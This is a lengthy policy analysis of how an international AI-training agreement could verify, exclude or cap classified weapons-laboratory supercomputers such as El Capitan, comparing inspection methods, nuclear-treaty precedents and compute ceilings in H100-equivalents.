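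In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a system that showed Russian officials whether a classified plutonium component passed each test without revealing the measurements. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together and rehearsed an inspection with a mock weapon containing cobalt instead of plutonium. These trials showed that the equipment could report a result while hiding the data behind it. Getting both sides to trust the equipment was harder, because the host must be sure that it leaks nothing and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass.

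A unit for El Capitan could run a classifier on the power readings and show once a month whether it had detected a large training run. The detailed readings would never leave the building. Baker and colleagues suggest some safeguards borrowed from the IAEA. Inspectors would read the devices on site with the owner present, and the owner could open a random sample to look for unauthorised functions.

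Computers differ from warheads in two ways that make their use harder to verify. First, an operator can rewrite a program to change its power use, but cannot use software to change the physical properties of plutonium. Researchers have not yet shown that any signal appears in every large training run and in no weapons simulation. The template approach does not need such a signal, but Kimpson points out that the hard problem, both in warhead verification and in his own method, is proving that the template is authentic. Second, two governments might agree on a reference warhead after long negotiation, but they could not repeat that process for every new version of a weapons code.

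A red light would also be hard to resolve. The laboratory might have an innocent explanation, such as a new simulation method, but be unable to give it without revealing secret work. Managed access could let inspectors see the racks and meters, but not the job that triggered the red light.

### Asking the people who run the machine

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects usually involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. They propose having employees regularly visit an office secured by the verifier, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant.

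Staff at a weapons laboratory have security clearances and could be prosecuted for describing secret work to a foreign inspector. Chinese employees would face similar risks under their country's secrecy law. Each country would have to let staff answer narrow questions, such as whether they knew of any training run above the limit. Even then, staff chosen for their loyalty might stay silent, and only a few might know what a particular job was for.

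### What is ready, and what is not

Inspectors could start by using fairly ordinary equipment to count the chips, meter the electricity and confirm when a machine was switched off. They could also inspect its unclassified work and interview staff if their governments allowed it. Together these measures might rule out a run that needed most of El Capitan's computing time for a year, but not one short enough to finish in a weekend.

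Methods for identifying what the chips are computing need more development, which Harack and colleagues expect to take about five years. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by its power use is likely to be difficult against a determined state. It would be easier if the verifier had temporary access to the code, but a weapons laboratory would refuse that. They are more hopeful about attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. One version might take less than two years to design and test. However, a weapons laboratory would have to let a device approved by a rival read the memory of its most secret computer.

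Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers could record the power use and network traffic of Tuolumne, the smaller, unclassified version of El Capitan, during large physics simulations, mixed-precision calculations and real AI training runs, then measure how often a classifier mistook one type of work for another. China could do the same on LineShine. Both countries would learn whether the method worked well enough to include in a treaty, and neither would have to reveal a weapons code.

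## What would be lost if classified machines were excluded?

Inspectors cannot yet check a weapons machine's work without risking its secrets, so negotiators might prefer to exclude such machines. If they excluded only a few named machines, other states would lose little under an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs, but a great deal under MIRI's much lower limits. If they excluded whole military sites, or all national security work, they could eventually exempt much of the computing the agreement was meant to restrict.

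An exclusion could exempt a machine only from declaration and inspection, or from the agreement's limits as well. Under the narrower exclusion, a banned training run at a weapons laboratory would still be a breach, and an employee who knew of it could report it as a violation. The run would be legal under the broader exclusion, which resembles the EU AI Act's exemption for military systems. A rival would have little reason to sign an agreement with the broader exclusion, so the narrower one is the more serious proposal.

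### The case for leaving them out

No inspection method protects weapons secrets as well as keeping inspectors away. Information barriers and power meters might leak in ways their designers did not foresee, and a government cannot recover a secret once a rival has it. Keeping inspectors away also benefits the inspecting states, since none of them wants warhead designs to spread to more countries.

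The Senate may also refuse to approve a treaty that does not exclude classified machines. In a full Senate, 34 opponents could block it. The Additional Protocol took more than ten years to get from signature to entry into force, even though it had a national security exclusion and dealt mostly with civil sites. Asking the Senate to open Livermore's computers to China would be a far larger request. But the Senate did consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no general exclusion, although Congress then gave the President a power, not recognised by the convention, to refuse inspections. Nobody has yet put an AI agreement to a vote, so what the Senate would require is a guess.

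Supporters can add that the excluded capacity would be small. El Capitan has about 3% of the capacity of the largest company site. According to figures in Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million AI chips to an owner, and El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators equal 1% of that number. Any first count of the world's chips would have much larger errors from other causes.

The strength of this argument depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, those by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. El Capitan would have to stop its weapons work for about 22 months to complete one, so other states would lose little by excluding it. (Miotti and colleagues would also ban any machine faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which El Capitan exceeds about fourfold.) Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴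 FLOP, El Capitan could complete a banned run every 16 hours, which is about 550 a year, or 55 if it spent a tenth of its time on them.

The excluded capacity would also become more useful over time. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then two years from now El Capitan would need 37 days to train a model as capable as one that takes it 331 days today. MIRI's draft would restrict research on such methods, but a laboratory exempt from inspection could do that research unobserved.

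### Why the nuclear precedent is a poor fit

The IAEA has accepted national security exclusions for decades, but they would hide more under an AI agreement. The United States is allowed nuclear weapons, so the IAEA misses no breach by staying out of Los Alamos. An AI limit would bind the United States and China, so a banned training run on El Capitan would break the agreement, and excluding classified machines would remove the main way to detect it.

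A closer comparison is with a country such as Japan, which has promised not to build nuclear weapons. The safeguards agreements that such countries sign give them no general right to exclude military sites. One narrow exception lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, chiefly submarine fuel. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. An equivalent rule for computers would let a government keep a machine's work secret but still require it to declare the machine's capacity.

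AI models also spread more easily than plutonium. A laboratory could train a model on an excluded machine and copy it to hundreds of declared sites. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether chips are creating a new AI than to verify whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. Inspectors at the declared sites might therefore see only permitted use of a finished model and not realise that it came from a banned training run.

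### Excluding a machine, a site or a kind of work

If the agreement excluded El Capitan by name and listed its 44,544 accelerators, other states would know the machine's maximum computing capacity. If Livermore bought another 10,000 accelerators, the exclusion would not cover them and the laboratory would have to declare them.

If the agreement excluded the Livermore site instead, it would exempt whatever the laboratory installed later. If Livermore replaced El Capitan's accelerators one for one with the Rubin GPUs that Los Alamos has ordered, and these performed as Los Alamos expects, the excluded capacity could rise from about 44,000 to more than 500,000 H100-equivalents. The higher figure is about half the capacity of OpenAI's site at Abilene.

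Excluding all military bases would leave a wider gap, because private companies may soon have AI data centres on some of them, and their ordinary AI work could then escape inspection. *Military use and development of data centers*, from the Texas television station KXXV, describes a Defense Department request for private AI data centres on unused land by bases, including a 207-acre site at Fort Hood. Under the Army's 50-year leases, spare computing power could be sold commercially. The Army is going ahead with data centres after a call for ideas drew 200 proposals, according to Myers's *The Army wants to build a better data center* (2026).

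An exclusion for national security work would have no geographic boundary, because companies also run computers for classified work. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, describes a cloud service on which companies can do classified work. Constantin reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026) that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defence contractor Leidos are building an AI cloud for American intelligence and defence customers. It will run in data centres accredited for highly classified work. Other states would have to trust the American government's account of which company computers were doing secret work.

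Governments can also stretch the term. When opponents of AI data centres in Mississippi sued over pollution, the US Justice Department argued that the country needed the sites for national security (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). The case did not concern an international agreement, but the government could make the same argument to inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose. If such an agreement also excluded military facilities, it would exempt the sites it was meant to cover.

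| What the text excludes | What it shelters at first | How the gap could grow |
|---|---|---|
| A named machine | El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators | Only if the parties amend the entry |
| A site | Every computer at Livermore | The laboratory installs more or faster chips |
| A category of work | Any computer doing national security work, including rented ones | The government moves work to new sites or relabels existing work |

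### Restricted work could move inside

A ban on large training runs everywhere else would make the excluded machines more valuable. A government that feared falling behind could move AI researchers, code and data into a weapons laboratory and continue training there. Baker and colleagues point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. Suspicion could therefore damage an agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

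The United States has already considered training company models on secret data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to do this in accredited data centres. Previously, language models on classified networks could access secret data but not learn from it. Under the plan, the data centre would combine a copy of a company's model with the data, and company staff would have access only in rare cases and with security clearance. The Pentagon intended to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

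Such training may well be fine-tuning, which needs little computing power. But a site equipped for fine-tuning would already have much of what a larger project needs, including the model, the security arrangements and some cleared engineers. Outsiders would have trouble telling when fine-tuning had grown into a larger project.

Supporters of exclusion could reply that a fixed list would limit the problem. Each state would name its excluded machines on joining, give the number and type of chips in each, and add nothing without the other parties' consent. Any AI work moved to El Capitan would then have to share that one machine with the weapons programme. The parties could also keep new AI sites away from excluded ones. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty, which barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch facilities, as a precedent for using separation to make monitoring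 easier. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest keeping AI data centres off military installations, where inspections are more likely to expose sensitive information.

A fixed list of excluded machines would limit the damage if it were accurate, but other states could not confirm the chip counts without visiting. The agreement would also need a rule on replacements, since a successor to El Capitan could be many times as powerful. A list of machines with their locations and chip counts is also already a compute declaration in its simplest form, which is awkward for supporters of the exclusion. A laboratory that objected only to inspectors could accept such a list, but a state that did not want to admit that a machine existed would gain nothing from it and might leave the machine off.

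### What satellites and power records would show

Outsiders could still watch excluded machines from a distance. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The image classifier in the study behind that figure missed four sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. MIRI estimates, in the notes to its draft on If Anyone Builds It, that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about the same size.

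El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts during its benchmark run, well above the threshold. However, its chips are more efficient than those the threshold is based on. El Capitan uses about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply 1 kilowatt, though the benchmark figure may leave out some of the building's cooling. A machine a third of El Capitan's size would draw just under 10 megawatts, have nearly 15,000 H100-equivalents and finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

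Venado is well below the threshold. At 1 kilowatt for each of its 2,560 H100-equivalents, it would draw about 2.6 megawatts, within the range of the sites the classifier missed. It could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 days. The public knows about Venado because Los Alamos chose to announce it, and a similar unannounced machine might escape notice.

A supercomputer is also easier to hide at a large laboratory than in an open field. Cooling towers reveal a 10-megawatt site only because they look out of place beside a small building. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. On a campus with many large buildings, the same equipment would stand out less.

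Electricity records would narrow the search only a little. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drawing more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and large hospitals can have similarly steady demand, so a large, steady load does not identify an AI site. The suspected state's utilities would also have to hand over their records. Internet traffic would reveal even less, because the data that chips exchange during training stay inside the building and a classified machine is on an isolated network.

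None of this reveals what a machine is doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a site's energy consumption to estimate how many operations it has done, but even a good estimate would not distinguish physics calculations from AI work. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement to stronger methods. If an agreement excluded El Capitan, other states could keep looking for hidden sites but would have no agreed way to account for the work of a machine they already know exists.

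### Chip records and Chinese processors

Sales records can indicate an excluded machine's size without a visit. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million chips with known owners, out of 20.2 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too. That would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which would roughly limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

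A million chips would still be enough for more than 20 machines with as many accelerators as El Capitan. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The original sales records would not show who has those chips now, and ownership records do not show where a chip is or what it does.

Tracking imports works even less well for machines built with Chinese processors. Wasil and colleagues propose comparing a country's imports of AI hardware with the needs of its declared sites, since a surge in imports would point to an undeclared site. They list local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways to evade this check. OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and LineShine all use processors designed in China. If Chinese factories also made them, the finished chips never crossed a border and would not appear in import records.

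A worldwide count limited to AI accelerators would also miss OceanLight and LineShine. If LineShine can train models at the speed of its mixed-precision benchmark, it has about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the two machines together have more than half of El Capitan's capacity.

Inspectors at Chinese chip factories could close the gap for future processors. Wasil and colleagues list factory inspections as a way to establish how many chips a plant makes. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that any state could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But inspections would not count the processors China has already installed, and China would have to admit foreigners to plants that American export controls already target.

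If both countries excluded their classified machines, the United States might lose more information than China, even if the Senate had insisted on the exclusion. China could estimate the capacity of the American machines from press releases and AMD's sales, while the United States would have much less information about Chinese machines that no scientist had described.

### Are there large secret AI sites already?

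Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities "likely don't exist today". This was their judgement, and they did not survey military sites. It fits their view that large data centres need power lines that satellites can see, and that probably none run on buried lines. They warned that such facilities could appear as governments recognised the strategic importance of superintelligence, and that the possibility of secret sites could undermine an agreement.

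The American projects announced in 2026 do not contradict them, because the companies and the Army described their plans publicly. The projects do show that the United States is adding AI computing for secret work, some of it in buildings that companies run. The more immediate problem may be that outsiders cannot check the work done at publicly known sites.

There is little evidence either way for China. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice El Capitan's capacity. Chinese operators kept OceanLight, a very large machine, out of the official rankings for years, but the trade press revealed its existence about seven months after its reported benchmark run.

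An exclusion could make MIRI's judgement out of date. Without one, a government that wanted a large secret AI site would have to hide the building, the power supply and the chip purchases, and would break the agreement by not declaring them. If the agreement excluded military sites, the same government could build openly on a base and would need to hide only the work.

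## Could classified machines be capped instead?

Under a cap, a state could keep inspectors away from the work on its classified machines as long as their combined capacity stayed below an agreed limit. A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents per state would just fit the large American machines now in service. But that capacity would also be enough for more than 600 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, and MIRI's draft bans runs above that size. A cap therefore suits an agreement that restricts only much larger runs.

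Treaties have capped military programmes without exposing their secrets. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, whose parties exchanged lists of their largest warships, promised to notify each other of replacements and scrapped dozens of ships to meet tonnage limits. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons but did not regulate the weapons' design.

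For computers, the closest published idea is Scher and Thiergart's proposal to excuse a data centre from further monitoring if inspectors confirm that it has too few chips, or the wrong type, for a large training run. El Capitan has plenty of suitable chips, so it would not qualify, and leaving it unmonitored would be a political concession. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may learn to combine small clusters for one large run, which is a reason to cap each state's total rather than each machine.

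### Four possible units

| Unit | What it limits | How to check it | What erodes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | The number of AI chips | Count them | Faster chips; processors that don't count as accelerators |
| FLOP/s at a stated precision | Training speed | Count chips and multiply by an agreed speed for each model | New number formats and better training methods |
| Electrical power | The size of the installation | Meter the supply | More computing per watt |
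| Total FLOP per year | The amount of work done | Logs or sensors that show use | Better training methods, but not faster chips |

Accelerators are the easiest to count, but a new Rubin GPU would count the same as one of Venado's much slower GPUs. LineShine and OceanLight would count as zero because they have no accelerators.

A limit on speed avoids both problems if it specifies the right numerical precision. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* lists a peak of 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits and 20 exaflop/s at 8 bits for Lux, which is at Oak Ridge. That makes Lux about a ninth as fast as El Capitan at 64 bits and almost a quarter as fast at 8 bits.

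Newer hardware widens the difference. According to NVIDIA (2026), a single Vera Rubin rack offers 7 exaflop/s for AI but only 5 petaflop/s of native 64-bit performance. A ceiling equal to El Capitan's 64-bit peak would let a laboratory install 558 of these racks, with a total AI speed of about 3,900 exaflop/s, compared with 87 exaflop/s for El Capitan at 8 bits. Even if part of that gap exists because NVIDIA's figure uses a lower precision, a 64-bit ceiling would barely restrict AI.

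Scher and colleagues offer a better measure, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 15,824. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits keeps the same score, so a new number format does not automatically change a machine's total. Inspectors would need a test or a trustworthy data sheet to score custom processors such as LineShine's.

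Power is simple to measure but a poor guide to AI capacity. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports 52 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt for LineShine and 61 billion for El Capitan, so the two are fairly similar in efficiency for physics. If LineShine trains models at the speed of its mixed-precision benchmark, El Capitan does about three times as much training per megawatt. A 30-megawatt ceiling would then allow El Capitan and forbid LineShine, even though LineShine is slower for AI.

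An annual limit on FLOP would restrict computation directly, but simulations would count toward it too. Running constantly at its 64-bit peak, El Capitan would do 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Weighted by the number of bits, that equals 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits. A limit high enough to allow that much simulation would also allow 350 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. A separate limit on AI could be lower, but inspectors would then have to know what the machine was doing.

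Speed at a stated precision is the best of the four, with H100-equivalents as the unit.

### What 50,000 H100-equivalents would allow

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the training possible in a year is:

50,000 × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Size of training run | Time for one run | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 14 hours | About 620 |
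| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.3 days | About 156 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.9 days | About 62 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 293 days | 1 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 19 months | None |

The times are for one machine, or several working together, running AI work at full capacity. A state that split its allowance across separate sites would probably take longer to complete the largest runs.

El Capitan has about 44,200 H100-equivalents and Venado has 2,560. Tenaya, Livermore's single-rack classified machine, adds around 500 if its rack is as full as El Capitan's, bringing the total to about 47,200. Classified clusters with ordinary processors would add an uncertain amount. Data Center Dynamics rates Crossroads at 30 petaflop/s, equivalent to only 30 H100s, but it would count for more if its processors are faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

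Starlight, the first part of Mission, would bring the total to about 49,000. Los Alamos could then add only about 85 more Rubin GPUs before the United States reached the ceiling.

In China, OceanLight has about 6,000 H100-equivalents and LineShine perhaps 20,000. Both would fit easily within the allowance, even if they counted as classified. Nobody outside China knows how much of the allowance its secret machines already use.

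### When the next machine arrives

A fixed ceiling could quickly become too low. SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating* gives the peak output of Sierra, which ran for about seven years, as 94.64 petaflop/s. The measured speed of its successor, El Capitan, is 19 times that, close to the factor of 20 that SIGNAL Media quotes from Livermore. If El Capitan's own successor brought a similar gain in AI performance, it would have about 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 18 times the ceiling.

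El Capitan is almost 20 times as fast as Sierra but uses less than three times as much power, based on SlashGear's figure of 11 megawatts for Sierra. A power ceiling would have missed most of the increase in speed.

HPE promises in a Business Wire release that Mission will be four times as fast as Crossroads. That figure is a poor guide to the change in AI compute, because Crossroads has no GPUs. Starlight alone would have more than 50 times the H100-equivalents that Crossroads gets from its 64-bit rating. Even a fourfold gain on El Capitan would give 177,000 H100-equivalents, over three times the ceiling.

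New machines also arrive more often than every seven years, because a country with several laboratories replaces them at different times. ITPro's *The long goodnight* describes countries that organise their national centres so that a new machine arrives about every 18 months. Purchases begin long before delivery. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *ATS-5* dates the draft specification for the Mission supercomputer to September 2023 and its planned acceptance to August or September 2027. A new ceiling could therefore apply to machines that governments had already ordered, but the long lead time would also let them announce replacements years ahead.

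The agreement would also have to include a grace period in which a laboratory could keep its old machine while moving to a new one. Livermore started moving El Capitan to the classified network in March 2025 and kept its older machine, Sierra, until that autumn. Without a grace period, a laboratory near its ceiling would have to shut down the old machine before it knew that its weapons codes worked on the new one.

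### Checking the ceiling from outside

Inspectors could verify much of a machine's compliance with a cap without entering the machine room while classified work was running. None of the four steps below would be foolproof, and the last three are partly new suggestions.

Inspectors could count the chips at delivery. LeGendre and Bertsch report that El Capitan's compute nodes arrived between March and May 2024, so inspectors could have counted them during one three-month stay. Sandia National Laboratories puts the number of nodes at 11,136. At four accelerators each, that makes 44,544 accelerators, which matches Livermore's published total. Arms inspectors have long counted missiles and watched factory gates, and MIRI's draft would let inspectors observe chip transfers, but applying such inspections to a weapons laboratory's computers would be new.

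**Inspectors could examine a machine before its classified work begins.** El Capitan's administrators got access in June 2024, nine months before the machine moved to the classified network. Researchers used it to develop a prize-winning tsunami warning system before classified operations began (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Sequoia, an earlier Livermore machine, also ran unclassified work first (*Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*). During such a period, inspectors could count chips and measure training speed without seeing any weapons data. El Capitan's acceptance tests already included a neural network program.

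This step comes from the laboratories' usual practice. The main draft agreements do not appear to provide for it, so negotiators would have to add it. Mission will run only classified work, but inspectors could visit during the several months its timetable leaves between delivery and acceptance. The laboratory would want to search the machine afterwards for hidden devices, and inspectors would need seals or cameras at the entrances to detect chips brought in later.

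It is too late to inspect El Capitan directly. However, its nodes would exactly fill 87 racks at 128 nodes each, so inspectors could roughly check the total by counting covered racks during a maintenance shutdown. They would have to trust that the racks were full of the declared chips.

Baker and colleagues propose power meters inside data centres, but a weapons laboratory might prefer one on the supply line outside its secure buildings that reported only the highest reading each month. At El Capitan's efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 34 megawatts, so a jump to 70 megawatts would call for an explanation. But the meter would not detect a switch to more efficient chips, and it might also record power used by lasers, offices and other equipment, so it could support a chip count but not replace one.

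A retired supercomputer can hold a lot of capacity. Sierra was still the 14th most powerful machine on the TOP500 list when El Capitan went online, Afifi-Sabet noted in Live Science. Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, told Livermore's users that Sierra and two smaller machines, Lassen and RZAnsel, had been retired, but other states would want more than a notice to confirm that the machines are gone.

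MIRI's draft would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The scrapping of warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is an early precedent. For a classified machine, staff could first remove storage and anything else that might hold secrets, then destroy the accelerators in front of inspectors. This sequence is a suggestion, and it would work only if the laboratory agreed that the bare chips held no secrets.

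### Does stewardship need growing computers?

Los Alamos National Laboratory argues that modernising the stockpile "necessitates continuous improvements in our computational capabilities". It expects Mission to cut the time its largest simulations take from months to days and to run several at once. The laboratory also wants to study manufacturing defects, new materials and possibly other delivery vehicles.

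A ceiling on AI performance could hurt this work badly if the laboratories had to buy chips designed for AI. At most 28 of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks would fit under a ceiling of 50,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the AI figure is for 4-bit numbers. Together they would provide 0.14 exaflop/s of native 64-bit performance, a twentieth of El Capitan's.

Chips with a smaller gap between 16-bit and 64-bit speed would leave much more room for physics under the same ceiling. Processors like OceanLight's, which are only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, could reach 12 exaflop/s at 64 bits, more than four times El Capitan's peak. The laboratories already use some hardware that suits this approach. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expects Mission's most complex three-dimensional simulations to run on its CPUs. But moving El Capitan's codes to such chips would take time and money, and demand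 for AI is pushing chip makers to favor 16-bit speed over 64-bit speed.

Some evidence also suggests that the laboratories can manage with less computing power. They maintained the stockpile with Sierra for seven years, and SIGNAL Media reports that the W87-1, a warhead now in development, is based on nuclear components that the United States has already tested. Neither fact shows how much computing an ageing stockpile will need in 2035. The laboratories' own staff are best placed to judge, but they have an interest in larger machines, and outsiders cannot check their answer without the secret results.

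### Is any secret capacity too much?

An allowance of 50,000 H100-equivalents is far too high for critics who want strict limits on AI. It is more than 3,000 times what MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to violate it, and this allowance could exceed MIRI's limit in less than a day.

Supporters could reply that the ceiling should depend on the size of run that the agreement bans. At the same speed and utilisation, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take about 80 H100-equivalents, reaching 10²⁵ would take 800, and reaching 10²⁷ would take about 80,000. A ceiling of 50,000 is therefore reasonable if the ban starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, because a secret run of that size would take 19 months and stop all other work. A cap would not work with MIRI's thresholds, because the ceiling would have to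 be about 80 H100-equivalents, which is less than one rack of El Capitan.

A capped machine could still complete a slow training run, and better training methods would shorten it. If efficiency tripled in a year, a machine at the ceiling could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in about six and a half months. To keep the same protection, negotiators would have to lower the ceiling by two-thirds each year, while the laboratories would want to raise it about twentyfold every seven years. A ceiling also would not stop a state from running or fine-tuning a finished model in secret.

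### Equal ceilings, unequal effects

A limit of 50,000 would constrain the United States almost at once, because El Capitan already uses most of it. China might have room to expand, or it might have more classified capacity than outsiders know about, in which case it would have to retire machines or open them to inspectors.

The same allowance also matters more to a country with less computing elsewhere. Global Times quotes a Chinese official who put China's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 exaflop/s in September 2026. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, and the allowance would be about 2% of it. ITPro reports that the 96 large AI sites Epoch AI tracks have 15.8 million H100-equivalents in total, many of them in American companies' data centres.

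Negotiators could give each state a different ceiling based on the machines it already has, but that would reward governments for building more before they signed. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s. Equal ceilings also have a drawback, because if 20 states each used their full allowance, their secret machines would total a million H100-equivalents, about as many as OpenAI's site at Abilene.
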